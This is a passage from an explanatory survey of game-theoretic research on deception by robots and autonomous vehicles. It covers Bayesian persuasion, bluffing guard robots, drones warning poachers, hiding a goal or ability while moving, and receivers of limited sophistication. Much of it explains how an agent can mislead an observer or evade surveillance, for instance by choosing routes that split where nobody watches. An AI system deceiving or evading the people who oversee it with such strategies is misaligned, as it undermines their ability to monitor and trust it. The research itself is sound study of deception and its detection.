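| Free message, best policy for the robots | 50% | Always | 1.8 | 0.4 |

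Weak robots bluff half the time both under the best binding policy and when advancing is costly, but the party responds differently. In the costly game, a weak robot chooses after it learns its type, so the party must challenge often to keep half of the weak robots from advancing. A binding policy holds back the same half without any challenges, so the party can retreat every time. Each robot that the policy keeps silent would get 3 instead of 0 by transmitting, so the policy would fail if these robots could choose for themselves.

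### Reading the best policy off a graph

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a general solution to problems of this kind. In its leading example, a prosecutor chooses an investigation and must report its result to a judge, who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

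Their method uses a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the guard robot, the horizontal axis is p, the probability the party assigns to the robot being strong. When p is below one third, the party challenges and only strong robots get anything, so the robot's expected payoff is p. At one third, the expected payoff jumps to 3 and stays there as p increases.

A signalling policy replaces the prior with several posteriors that average to it, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can produce any such set of posteriors. If there are two posteriors, the sender's payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line that joins the corresponding points on the graph. At a prior of 0.2, a sender who gives no information gets the height of the graph itself, which is 0.2. Under an honest policy, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 3) and its height at 0.2 is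 0.6. The highest available line runs from (0, 0) to (1/3, 3), and its height there is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the curve of the best achievable heights at every prior the concave closure.

The endpoints of the line also give the policy. The prior is six tenths of the way from 0 to 1/3, so 60% of robots must transmit. A transmitting robot is weak with probability 2/3, so the share of weak robots that transmit is

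(2/3 × 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5.

Two features of this solution hold widely. When the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain it is right, just as the party challenges only robots it knows are weak. When she remains uncertain, she is usually indifferent between two actions, because if she clearly preferred the one she takes, the sender could bluff more often.

If the graph curves downwards everywhere (is concave), the sender should reveal nothing, and if it curves upwards everywhere (is convex), the sender should reveal everything. The delivery robot's graph is convex. Its average loss is the dispatcher's error plus b², so its best policy is complete accuracy, which would cut the loss from 0.041 to 0.01. Without a binding policy, the robot cannot credibly promise to be accurate, because once it has read its gauge it would want to add 0.1 to the reading.

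Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more than a binding policy does. So a guard robot that can only inform the party about its strength, without changing the party's payoffs, can never average more than 1.8.

### When the best policy reveals, hides or misinforms

Kazıklı and colleagues study which policy a committed sender should choose. They show that if sender and receiver have identical payoffs, it is always best to reveal everything, which follows from a classical result by David Blackwell. If the game is zero-sum, it is always best to convey no information. The receiver's best action given its beliefs is then also the worst one for the sender, so better information can only hurt the sender. For the same reason, false trails gained the hiding robot nothing against a seeker that expected them.

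Between these extremes, they study a receiver that gets 1 for identifying the type correctly and 0 otherwise. In the example of the depot that sends out loaded robots and empty decoys, the thief is such a receiver if he dislikes both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose that 80% of the robots are loaded and that the depot can commit to a policy for what each one broadcasts. The paper's result for two types then gives the following.

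| Depot's gain if the thief takes a loaded robot for a decoy | Depot's gain if the thief takes a decoy for a loaded robot | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | Reveal everything |
| 5 | 5 | Hide everything |
| 1 | 10 | Hide everything |
| 10 | 1 | Misinform |

A depot that benefits from neither mistake should reveal whether each robot is loaded. A depot that gains at least as much from mistakes about decoys, the rarer type, can withhold this information, since the thief then treats every robot as loaded and is wrong about every decoy. If 20% of the robots are decoys and the depot gains 1 from each mistake about a loaded robot and 10 from each mistake about a decoy, it gains an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 per robot.

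When the gains are 10 and 1, hiding would yield only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The depot wants the thief to overlook loaded robots, but they are so common that if every robot broadcast "empty", the thief would still assume that each was loaded. The depot should have all the decoys and a quarter of the loaded robots broadcast "empty". A robot that broadcasts "empty" is then equally likely to be loaded or a decoy, and the thief, with ties broken in the depot's favour, leaves it alone. The loaded robots protected by this policy make up a fifth of all the robots, so the depot's expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Only a randomised policy, which Kazıklı and colleagues classify as misinformation, can make a receiver mistake the common type for the rare one.

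The guard robots' policy is in the same class. Weak robots are the more common type, and they gain when the party mistakes them for strong ones. The two-type result does not strictly apply, because a mistaken challenge harms the party more than a mistaken retreat, but the graph leads to the same answer.

Misinformation also depends on a jump in the sender's payoff. For receivers that try to identify the type, Kazıklı and colleagues prove that the best policy reveals either everything or nothing if the sender's expected payoff changes continuously with the receiver's belief. The payoff is continuous only if the sender is indifferent between two actions whenever the receiver is. The guard robot is far from indifferent, since its expected payoff jumps from 1/3 to 3 when the party's belief reaches one third.

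With more than two types, the number of possible policies is enormous, but for the same kind of receiver the search can be limited to posteriors that assign certainty to one type or equal odds to several. There are 7 such posteriors for three types and 1,023 for ten. If honesty is the best policy without randomisation, randomising can improve on it only if mixing some pair of types does, so only pairs need checking.

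### Drones that signal to poachers

Conservation drones in South Africa use thermal cameras to look for poachers at night. A drone cannot arrest anyone, but it can switch on a light to warn poachers that rangers are coming. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) notes that poachers ignore such warnings if drones overuse them. It describes an optimal scheme in which a drone always signals when a ranger is nearby and signals with a carefully chosen probability when none is.

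This is the guard robots' policy, except that the drone signals a nearby ranger instead of strength. Suppose a ranger is near one site in five, and a poacher gets 1 from a successful raid, −2 if caught and 0 for leaving. These payoffs are the same as the party's, so a drone with no ranger nearby can light up half the time and the poacher will still leave. The rangers' payoffs are different because they may prefer catching a poacher to scaring one off. Suppose they get 1 for an arrest, 0 if the poacher leaves and −3 for a successful raid.

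| Use of the light | Rangers' average payoff |
|---|---|
| Never | −2.2 |
| Only when a ranger is near | −2.4 |
| Always when a ranger is near, half the time otherwise | −1.2 |

The warning light is worth using here only because it sometimes misleads poachers. Honest warnings are worse than none because they drive away only the poachers whom rangers would have caught, while the others can infer from the lack of a light that it is safe to continue.

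*To Signal or Not To Signal* (Bondi, Oh and colleagues, 2020) extends the basic scheme to allow for a drone failing to detect a poacher and a poacher failing to see the light. The defender divides rangers and drones among a network of sites and commits to a plan that covers patrols, signals and responses. The poacher knows the plan's probabilities but not where the rangers and drones are on a given night. He picks a site, sees a light, an unlit drone or nothing, and then continues or runs away. If a drone detects him, nearby rangers respond. If he goes undetected, each ranger moves to a neighbouring site chosen in advance.

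A drone that has detected nothing may still switch on its light. The poacher cannot tell whether the drone has seen him, and a ranger may be on the way to check the site even if it has not. Harvard's engineering school quotes Bondi as saying the team wanted to make poachers "uncertain as to whether they have been detected", and asks how often rangers can use the ploy before poachers catch on. In the model, poachers know about the ploy from the start, and they leave because the light is a real warning often enough that staying is not worth the risk.

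Bondi and colleagues prove that the defender never benefits from drones that miss more poachers, since the defender could always get the same result from a better drone by ignoring some of its detections. They also show that the loss from overlooking the chance that poachers miss the light can be arbitrarily large. In simulations with ten sites, one ranger and three drones, raising the share of poachers the drones missed from 0 to 90% cut the defender's expected payoff, which can be negative, by 12% under a plan that allowed for misses and by 210% under one that assumed perfect detection. In a simulated park based on a real one, with 30% of poachers missed, the plan that assumed perfect detection did worse than a single ranger with no drones.

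These simulated poachers know the plan and respond to it optimally. The team has flown a drone with automatic detection in South Africa, but its results for the signalling plan come from simulations, so they do not show how real poachers react to the light.

### Does software bind a robot?

A robot that follows a fixed program cannot change its policy when it finds that it is weak, but this makes it a committed sender only if the receiver can also see the policy and rely on it. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is realistic. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol any subjects. In both cases, someone other than the sender can hold the sender to the policy. A guard robot's owner, by contrast, may be able to replace its software overnight, and an intruder cannot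 read the code.

The owner has a strong motive to replace the published policy. If the party trusts it, an update that makes every weak robot transmit raises the robots' average payoff from 1.8 to 3 and lowers the party's from 0.4 to 0. A party that knows such updates are free and undetectable should assume the owner has installed one. The policy is then no longer binding, the messages are cheap talk again, and the robots' average payoff is 0.2.

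Partial trust leads to results in between. Suppose the party believes that a share s of robots run the update, while the rest follow a published policy under which weak robots transmit with probability q. It retreats from a transmission only if

s + (1 − s)q ≤ 0.5.

| Share of robots the party believes run the update | Highest bluffing rate the policy can allow | Average payoff of robots that follow the policy |
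|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 44% | 1.67 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0% | 0.6 |
| More than 50% | None works | 0.2 |

A published bluffing rate of 50% is best when the party fully trusts the policy, but if the party assigns any positive probability to an update, it will challenge every robot. An owner that expects some suspicion should therefore publish a lower rate.

Breaches of a randomised policy are also hard to prove. Catching one weak robot transmitting "I am strong" would disprove a claim of complete honesty, but it is consistent with a policy that lets half of weak robots do so. A party that always retreats never learns which robots were weak, but it can still count transmissions. Under the policy, 60% of robots transmit, so ten transmissions in a row would happen only about 0.6% of the time, and an update that made every robot transmit would soon become obvious. Raising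 the bluffing rate from 50% to 60% would be harder to detect, because it would increase transmissions only from 60% to 68%. The party would have to observe more than 200 robots to have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Yet this small change would make retreating a mistake, because it lowers the chance that a transmitting robot is strong to 29%.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a weaker kind of commitment can achieve the same results. The sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private and may conceal it but cannot forge it. For guard robots, an independent workshop could run a strength test that every strong robot passes and half of the weak ones pass by luck. It would give each robot that passes a tamper-proof badge. Every robot with a badge would display it, and the party would treat a robot without one as weak. The robots would again average 1.8, and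 the party would have to trust the workshop and its badges but not the robots' software.

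## Hiding a goal while moving

A guard robot can keep its transmitter off, but a robot with a destination must move to reach it. An observer can compare each step with the robot's possible destinations. Waiting doesn't solve this, because the observer can interpret a pause too, and the robot still has to arrive. Each step therefore changes both the robot's position and the observer's belief about its goal. The step that brings the robot closest to its goal is often the most revealing, and a less revealing step tends to require extra distance, time or energy.

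The observer can also respond while the robot is moving, whereas the party in the guard-robot game saw one signal and acted once. An observer who learns the robot's goal halfway can use that knowledge for the rest of the journey, so the robot has to decide how long to hide its goal.

### Using a secret without giving it away

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this trade-off in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that they later published as *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. One of their examples applies to a robot thief at a storehouse with two doors. The goods are behind the same door every night, east or west with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. Each night the robot tries one door, while a guard locks one and leaves the other open. The robot scores 1 if it tries the door with the goods and finds it open, and 0 otherwise.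 The guard loses whatever the robot scores. The guard sees which door the robot tries but never learns the score.

If the game lasted one night, the robot would go straight to the goods and find the door open half the time, for an expected score of 1/2. Over many nights this plan fails, because the first attempt shows the guard where the goods are. The guard then locks that door every night, and the robot scores 0 from then on. If the robot instead tosses a coin each night to choose a door, its choices don't reveal where the goods are. It picks the door with the goods half the time and finds it open on half of those occasions, so it averages 1/4 a night however long the game lasts.

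Using the secret a little does not help for long either. Suppose that on one night the robot tries the door with the goods with probability 0.6. It expects 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.3 that night, instead of 0.25, but the guard now gives the door it tried a probability of 0.6. When the guard gives a door probability p, a robot that reveals nothing further can average

p × (1 − p)

by trying that door with probability 1 − p, which makes the guard indifferent about which door to lock. At p = 0.6 this is 0.24. The robot gains 0.05 once and loses 0.01 on every later night, so the bias is worthwhile only if fewer than five nights remain.

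Aumann and Maschler's general rule uses a graph of what the robot would average per round, at each belief p, if it ignored its secret. The robot's long-run average is the height of the graph's concave closure at the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow later applied the same graph to persuasion. For the two doors, the graph of p(1 − p) is already concave, so the robot should never reveal anything. The robot can guarantee this average even against a guard who knows its strategy, so it doesn't need a binding policy.

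In other games the robot should reveal part of its secret. Suppose the guard can protect either of two sites or stand halfway between them. The robot scores 4 if the guard protects the wrong site and 0 if the guard protects the true one. If the guard stands halfway, the robot scores 2 by heading for the true site and loses 2 by heading for the other.

A robot whose movements do not depend on which site is the true one heads for the true site half the time, so a guard who stands halfway holds it to an average of 0. A robot that always heads for the true site reveals it and also gets 0. The robot does better by choosing a site once, picking the true one with probability 3/4, and heading there every night. The guard then believes that site is the true one with probability 3/4. If the guard protects that site, the robot averages 1/4 × 4 = 1, and if the guard stands halfway, the robot averages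 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1. Protecting the other site would give the robot 3. The robot therefore averages 1 a night, which is the most it can guarantee itself.

This is compatible with the finding of Kazıklı and colleagues that a sender in a zero-sum game should convey nothing, because their sender only sends messages. This robot also benefits from acting on what it knows, and it cannot do so without leaving some evidence.

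### Two drones and two harbours

Aumann and Maschler's guard sees exactly what the robot chose, but real vehicles drift off course, so their movements are noisier evidence. Huang and Zhu's *Dynamic Games of Asymmetric Information for Deceptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2019; journal version 2021) models deception under these conditions, with any number of robots interacting over a fixed number of stages. Each robot knows its own type and which types the others might have. The next state, such as everyone's positions, depends on the current state, the robots' actions and types, and random noise. All the robots see the state, but not one another's types.

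After each stage, a robot uses the new state to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. With two types, it multiplies the odds of the true type by the ratio of the new state's probability under the true type to its probability under the false one. Suppose a pursuer starts with a probability of 0.1 for the true destination, or odds of 1 to 9. Four observations that are each three times as probable under the true destination multiply the odds by 81, and the belief rises to 0.9. The order of the observations does not affect the result, so later evidence can fully undo a misleading start. The noise gives every observation some probability under both types, so the belief never reaches 0 or 1.

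A fully rational robot would plan its whole journey anticipating these updates, including how its own movements will change the others' beliefs. Huang and Zhu call this perfect belief consistency, and the solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It is hard to compute because the robots must plan for every combination of positions and beliefs, so Huang and Zhu define easier versions in which robots anticipate only the next t updates. At level 0, a robot plans as though current beliefs will last to the end. It then takes one step, updates its beliefs and plans again. Its plans are inconsistent over time, because it keeps revising a plan it had expected to follow.

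Huang and Zhu solve the level-0 version for linear-quadratic games. "Linear" means that the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the actions, plus noise, and "quadratic" means that costs grow with the square of effort and of distance from a target. Under certain conditions on the cost and control matrices, there is exactly one level-0 equilibrium in which actions depend on the current state, and each robot's action has the form

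u = Fx + g,

where x is the current state. The matrix F and the vector g depend on the stage, the robot's type and the robots' current beliefs. Huang and Zhu calculate them backwards from the last stage with an extended form of the Riccati equations, which engineers use to find optimal controls. If neither a robot's movement nor its costs depend on anyone else, its action does not depend on beliefs either, so nobody can influence it by deception.

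Two measures describe the outcome. The stage of truth revelation is the first stage after which the observer's belief in the true type stays above a chosen level. An observer is deceivable up to a given stage if, whatever its initial belief, it is unlikely to have reached that point earlier. The price of deception compares costs with and without private types:

price of deception = (weighted total cost when types are public + η₀) ÷ (weighted total cost when types are private + η₀),

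where η₀ is a positive constant. Despite the name, a value above 1 means that deception lowers the total cost. The measure also hides who bears the cost. Suppose that private types raise a pursuer's cost from 60 to 70 and lower an evader's from 60 to 30. With equal weights and a negligible η₀, the price of deception is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2, even though the pursuer is worse off.

Huang and Zhu apply the model to a simulated chase between two drones that lasts 40 stages. The evader is heading for one of two harbours, Normandy or Calais, and the pursuer wants to end up close to the evader. The pursuer does not know which harbour is the target, and the evader may not know whether the pursuer is agile. In the simulations the target is Calais, but the evader first flies towards the midpoint between the harbours. In the version where it ignores the pursuer, it turns towards Calais about halfway through.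 Turning only in the last few stages would require a sprint, which the model penalises.

A pursuer that acts on uncertain beliefs about the evader's target, and updates them as the game goes on, ends up close to the evader whatever it believed at first. It does far worse if it copies the evader's path with a delay of one stage, or if it waits until the target is clear and then gives chase. The loss from waiting rises exponentially with the stage at which the target becomes clear, but it is still smaller than the loss from copying unless that happens after stage 34.

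The evader can also plant false intelligence before the chase to make the pursuer expect Normandy. This lowers the evader's cost if the pursuer never updates its belief from what it sees. If the pursuer does update, planting a larger error slightly raises the evader's cost. When the pursuer initially assigns Calais a probability above 0.65, both drones have lower costs if the pursuer updates.

A less agile pursuer gains if the evader initially believes it is agile, but an agile pursuer does not gain by posing as less agile. In the simulations, the pursuer initially gives Calais a probability of 0.1, and Huang and Zhu judge the benefit by how quickly and steadily that probability rises. They do not compare the pursuer's costs in the two cases, so the result shows that posing as agile helps a less agile pursuer learn, but not how much it helps in the chase.

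A player can hide its type for longer when the possible types are similar. When a less agile pursuer's manoeuvrability was 0.3, the evader could not identify the pursuer's type within 40 stages if the other type's value was between 0.26 and 0.36. Similarly, the pursuer takes longer to identify the target when the harbours are close together. The price of deception was above 1 in some simulations and varied little with the pursuer's initial belief or agility.

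The evader's ambiguity comes from its cost function, which penalises distance from both harbours almost equally until the last stage. The sum of the squared distances to two points is smallest at their midpoint, so the evader flies there. Milzman and Maity (2026), in *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, object that such hand-crafted costs induce the deception, which should instead emerge from the advantage of private information. The level-0 solution adds to the problem, because a robot that expects beliefs to stay fixed sees no benefit in moving to change them. The study is more informative about how a pursuer should respond to an ambiguous path than about when a robot should choose one.

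### Deception on the shortest path

In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) model a robot as an attacker moving through a network of locations towards one of two possible goals. During each move, a defender sends resources to one goal and cannot transfer them later. The attacker wants as few resources as possible at its true goal when it arrives, and the defender wants as many as possible. The attacker gets no reward for ambiguity itself, so it deceives the defender only to reduce the resources at its true goal.

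Suppose a robot starts at an intersection in a street grid. Depot A is four blocks north and two blocks west, and depot B is four blocks north and two blocks east, so each is six blocks away. 60% of robots are bound for A and 40% for B. For every block the robot travels, a defender posts one guard at A or B. If the defender knew the destination, it would post all six guards there.

The defender's equilibrium strategy follows the robot's progress towards A, the more likely goal. It posts a guard at A whenever the robot comes closer to A than it has been before, and at B otherwise. More generally, where steps have different lengths,

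P(defend A) = new progress towards A ÷ length of the step.

A robot bound for A cannot gain against this strategy. It has to reduce its distance to A from six blocks to zero, and each block of new progress adds a guard at A. It can wander towards B and draw guards there, but it will still face six guards when it reaches A.

A robot bound for B can do much better by going four blocks north first. Each of these blocks also brings it closer to A, and the defender posts four guards there. The robot then turns east, and the defender posts only two guards at B during the last two blocks. If the robot had gone east first, it would have faced four. On average, the defender gets 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 guards to the right place instead of 6.

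The robot bound for B takes a shortest path, so it deceives the defender without a detour. It gains because it shares its route with the more common robots, which are bound for A. Those robots gain nothing by going north first, but in equilibrium most of them must do so. If they all went west first, the defender would know that a robot going north was bound for B.

With obstacles, the best route to B may leave every shortest route to A and later approach A again. On that stretch the defender's strategy switches between the two goals, which is rational only if the defender considers them equally likely. Rostobaya and colleagues therefore have some of the robots bound for A follow the route to B for longer than they need to. For example, if 60 of 100 robots are bound for A and 40 for B, 40 of the 60 can stay on the shared route while the other 20 leave it early. The defender then sees 80 robots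 on the route, half of them bound for each goal. The 40 robots that take the detour to A lose nothing by it, because every block without new progress draws a guard to B.

Both types of attacker reveal their goal where their paths separate. If the more likely goal has prior probability b, attackers heading for it stay on the shared route for the longer stretch with probability (1 − b) ÷ b. The routes do not depend on b. Rostobaya and colleagues construct an equilibrium of this kind for any map on which the attacker can reach both goals from everywhere.

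They compare these routes with two styles of deceptive motion from earlier work by Anca Dragan and colleagues, who also showed such trajectories to people. An ambiguous path keeps both goals equally plausible for as long as possible, while an exaggerated path heads for the false goal. In random 20-by-20 grids, with 200 maps for each density of obstacles, both styles did worse than the equilibrium routes against the equilibrium defender, though ambiguity did better than exaggeration. With more obstacles, deception was less valuable on average but its value varied more, because a wall can either prolong the shared route or split it early.

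On one 10-by-10 grid, a defender that assumed attackers move efficiently placed slightly fewer units at the true goal, on average, than the equilibrium defender. The more likely goal was 15 steps away, and its prior probability was again 0.6. The equilibrium defender placed 15 units at the true goal when it was the more likely one and 6 when it was not, for an average of 11.4. The other defender, which treated detours as evidence about the goal, averaged 11. It placed 15 units against robots bound for the less likely goal but only 5 against robots that made a detour on their way to the more likely one.

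### Hiding an ability

A robot can reveal its destination while concealing its top speed. In *Deception in Turret Defense Game* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2025), two attackers approach a target, and a turret scores against an attacker by facing it before it arrives. The turret does not know the attackers' top speed. An earlier version of the work, *Deception in Differential Games* (2024), finds that fast attackers risk nothing by moving slowly at first and can speed up once the turret has committed itself.

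A numerical example shows why the turret cannot avoid the trap. Suppose it needs 4 seconds to turn to the left attacker, 5 to turn to the right one and 9 to swing between them. Slow attackers would arrive after 5 seconds on the left and 14 on the right, and fast attackers can move twice as fast. Against slow attackers, the turret should turn left first, because it can then stop both. If it knew the attackers were fast, it would turn right immediately, because the left attacker would arrive after 2.5 seconds, before the turret could face it.

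Now suppose fast attackers move slowly for two seconds while the turret turns left, then sprint. The left attacker arrives after 3.5 seconds, half a second before the turret faces it. The right attacker arrives after 8 seconds, a second before the turret can turn back to face it.

| Turret turns first | Slow attackers that score | Fast attackers that score after a slow start |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 |
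| Right | 1 | 1 |

If 30% of attacking pairs are fast, the turret does better to turn left, and an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 attackers score, compared with 0.3 under full information. Waiting to see how fast the attackers are helps the turret little, because it can wait only one second and still stop both slow ones. Fast attackers lose nothing by starting slowly, since one of them still scores if the turret turns right. If more than half of attacking pairs are fast, the turret turns right, so slow pairs also benefit without misleading anyone, because one of their attackers gets through.

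Milzman and Maity treat the timing of such a revelation as a choice. In their main example, there are two types of evader, each of which moves more easily along a different axis, and the pursuer does not know which type it faces. The pursuer sees how the evader moves but not how much effort the movement takes, so an evader can hide its type by moving as the other type would. As soon as the two types would move differently, the pursuer knows which one it faces. Each equilibrium therefore begins with the evader's type hidden and continues as an ordinary game with full information.

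Hiding its type requires no false move from an evader, but it prevents the evader from favouring the axis along which it moves more efficiently. Suppose that a unit of effort produces 1.5 units of speed along the strong axis and 1 along the weak one, as in the example if we ignore a factor common to both axes, and that the cost is the square of the effort. Moving at speed v then costs v² ÷ 2.25 ≈ 0.44v² along the strong axis and v² along the weak one. If both types must move identically and are equally common, the average cost is about 0.72v² along either axis.

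For each possible revelation time, Milzman and Maity solve the hidden phase with a single Riccati equation that uses the averaged cost of effort and takes the value of the later, open game as its end point. They then search for the time that gives the evader the highest expected payoff. In their simulation, which lasts 10 time units, the pursuer's controls start strong and weaken around time 5, while the evader's grow stronger. The evader does best there by hiding its type at first and revealing it partway through. When the controls change more abruptly, the best time to reveal is closer to 5 and the evader gains more by hiding.

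This timing makes sense because the evader can hardly move at first, so it gives up little by not favouring its strong axis, while a powerful pursuer could make good use of knowing which axis that is. After the change, the evader can use its strength and the pursuer is less able to counter it.

However, the gain is an average over both types, calculated before the evader learns its type. An evader that turns out to be strong in the direction leading away from the pursuer might prefer to use its strength immediately. Milzman and Maity acknowledge that an evader may want to abandon the plan once it knows its type, but leave the question for later work. Unless the evader would keep to the plan, the plan resembles the binding policies of persuasion games more than an equilibrium between robots that know their types. Milzman and Maity also show that any equilibrium must solve their search problem,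 but they do not show that every solution is an equilibrium.

### What the observer has to know

All these observers know the full list of possible types. If the robot in the street grid were heading for a third depot that the defender had never considered, every guard would go to the wrong place. Huang and Zhu's pursuer would have a similar problem, because its beliefs always sum to one over the harbours on its list. An unexpected route would make it more confident in whichever listed harbour fitted the route better, even if neither fitted well. Hypergame models, in which the players may understand the game differently, drop the assumption of a shared list.

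Errors about the prior can matter less. Rostobaya and colleagues' defender needs to know the map and which goal is more likely, but not how much more likely. If it thinks 90% of robots are bound for A when the true share is 60%, it posts its guards just as it would if it knew the true share. If it mistakenly believes B is more likely, robots bound for A will face two guards and robots bound for B will face six, so the defender gets an average of only 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6 guards to the right place, instead of 4.4.

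The observers also watch the whole journey. In the street grid, all robots on the equilibrium routes go north for the first four blocks, so a defender that couldn't see those blocks would do just as well. A defender that lost sight of the robot after the fourth block would keep posting guards at A, and robots bound for B would meet none. A defender with limited surveillance should therefore watch the places where routes separate, and a robot should choose a route that separates from the others where nobody can see it.

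The movement in these models is simple. Huang and Zhu's drones and Milzman and Maity's players control their velocity directly, and Rostobaya and colleagues' attacker moves from point to point without error. A heavier vehicle has to slow down or lean before it turns, which would reveal the turn earlier. The results also come from proofs and simulations, so they do not show whether a person or an independently designed robot would respond as the equilibrium requires.

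Wagner and Arkin's small wheeled robots drove through a real space, and the hider sometimes spoiled its false trail by knocking over the wrong markers. Similar errors could undo a strategy that relies on two types moving identically. Suppose a loaded robot tries to move like an empty one, but its slower acceleration makes each observation 1.1 times as probable for a loaded robot as for an empty one. An observer would barely notice the difference at any one stage. After 40 stages, however, the odds that the robot is loaded have grown by a factor of 1.1⁴⁰ ≈ 45, and an observer who started at 50% now puts the probability at about 98%.

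## Receivers who misunderstand the game

No sender can systematically mislead a receiver who updates its beliefs correctly and knows how each type of sender behaves. Yet people fool their enemies, sometimes with signals that cost almost nothing. Crawford's *Deceived while Rational* (2019) gives the example of the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a dummy army in the Thames Estuary to suggest they would land at Calais. The Germans concentrated their defences at Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy.

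Crawford admits the real history was much more complex, but even this simple version raises two puzzles. The two sides' interests were opposed, so in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored the dummies. And if the Allies expected the trick to work, they could have feinted at Normandy and taken Calais, the more valuable target.

### One step ahead

One explanation is that people reason about each other for only a few steps. Suppose the robot hiding in one of two corridors can leave tracks to either one with no effort. The simplest seeker assumes the tracks lead to the robot. Each higher-level player responds optimally to a player one level below.

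| Player | What it expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Level-0 seeker | Honest tracks | Follows the tracks |
| Level-1 hider | A seeker that follows the tracks | Leaves false tracks |
| Level-2 seeker | False tracks | Goes the other way |
| Level-3 hider | A seeker that goes the other way | Leaves true tracks |
| Level-4 seeker | True tracks | Follows the tracks |

The Allies behaved like the level-1 hider. Crawford's other example, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, involves the level-3 hider. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the dreadful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits and lights campfires on the Huarong Road. Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

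Deeper reasoning helps a player only if it puts that player exactly one level above its opponent. A level-3 hider loses to a level-0 seeker because the hider leaves true tracks and the seeker follows them.

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) mixes players of limited sophistication with fully rational ones, who know that the others exist. In the two corridors, let a share q of seekers follow the tracks, while the rest know q and the hider's strategy and respond optimally. The hider cannot tell which kind of seeker is coming. If it leaves false tracks with probability f, and f is at least one half, the rational seekers go against the tracks. The hider then escapes with probability

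q × f + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

The first term covers credulous seekers misled by false tracks, and the second covers rational seekers misled by true ones. Leaving true tracks more often than false ones never helps the hider, because every seeker would then follow the tracks. When q is above one half, the total rises with f, so the hider should always leave false tracks, and it escapes with probability q. When q is below one half, the total falls as f rises, so the hider should leave false tracks only half the time, and it escapes with probability one half.

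If 70% of seekers are credulous, the hider escapes all the credulous seekers, but the rational ones always find it. Without credulous seekers, a rational seeker would succeed only half the time, so both it and the hider benefit from their presence. If only 30% are credulous, every seeker succeeds half the time. The rational seekers go against the tracks about 71% of the time, so that half of all seekers follow the tracks. The hider then has no reason to prefer either kind of track, so the rational seekers' behavior protects the credulous ones from exploitation.

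In Crawford's model, rational players sometimes exploit less sophisticated ones without being fooled themselves. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that when less sophisticated players are rarer, everyone gets only what they would get if all players were rational.

### Why the lesser prize can be the better target

A small model with unsophisticated players on both sides can explain why the Allies did not reverse their trick. In the model, an attacker gains 2 from an undefended Calais, 1 from an undefended Normandy and 0 from a defended target, and the defender loses the same amount. 80% of attackers are overconfident, and they all attack Calais because they expect to fool the defender. Half of them announce Normandy and expect the defender to believe it, while the other half announce Calais and expect the defender to assume the opposite. The remaining 20% are rational. Among defenders, 40% believe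 what they hear and 60% are rational.

The rational defenders guard Calais whatever they hear, because most attackers go there and its loss costs more. A rational attacker can therefore compare two tricks:

- If it announces Normandy and attacks Calais, it fools only the credulous defenders and expects 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
- If it announces Calais and attacks Normandy, it finds every defender at Calais and gets 1.

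The attacker takes the lesser prize because too few defenders would fall for a feint at Normandy. If more than half of defenders were credulous, that feint would be the better choice. The rational defenders know that one in three attackers who announce Calais will land in Normandy, but they guard Calais because they would lose more on average by guarding Normandy.

Credulous receivers also explain why senders with a motive to exaggerate tend to do so. Equilibrium does not explain this, because the delivery robot's free messages would work equally well in equilibrium with their wordings swapped. The exaggeration arises when each side reasons in steps, starting from a receiver that believes the message. If the robot wants a workload 0.1 above the dispatcher's ideal and expects to be believed, it reports its charge as 0.1 higher than it is. A dispatcher that expects this subtracts 0.1, and a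 robot that expects the subtraction adds 0.2. The claim is too high wherever this reasoning stops, and a dispatcher that stops one step before the robot assigns the workload the robot wanted.

Crawford's real-world example is Henry Blodget, a stock analyst at Merrill Lynch. Between 1999 and 2001, he never gave an internet stock either of the two lowest ratings on a five-point scale, and he privately disparaged a company whose shares he was still recommending. An investor who didn't discount such ratings enough would have bought too much stock.

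### Beliefs about beliefs

A robot can reason this way explicitly if its model of the other party includes that party's model of the robot. Computer scientists often use the psychological term "theory of mind" for such programs. The programs cut off Harsanyi's infinite regress at a chosen depth. Within that depth, they can assign probabilities to several kinds of opponent instead of assuming a single level.

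Suppose a seeker thinks that 50% of hiders leave false tracks, 30% leave true tracks as a double bluff and 20% toss a coin. It expects false tracks with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so it goes the opposite way from the tracks. A hider that models this seeker correctly leaves true tracks and escapes. A more sophisticated seeker gives a probability of 0.8 to hiders that reason this way and 0.2 to the original mixture. It expects false tracks with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it follows the tracks and finds the hider.

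Another layer could reverse the hider's choice again. Only a hider that leaves false tracks exactly half the time is safe against every further layer, and this is its equilibrium strategy against fully rational seekers. A hider that uses a nested model of its opponent can do better than this cautious strategy if the model is accurate, but it can do worse if the model overestimates how many layers the opponent reasons through. The computation also grows quickly with depth. If each party considers three models of the other at every layer, five layers contain 3⁵ = 243 chains of beliefs.

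### Receivers who know only averages

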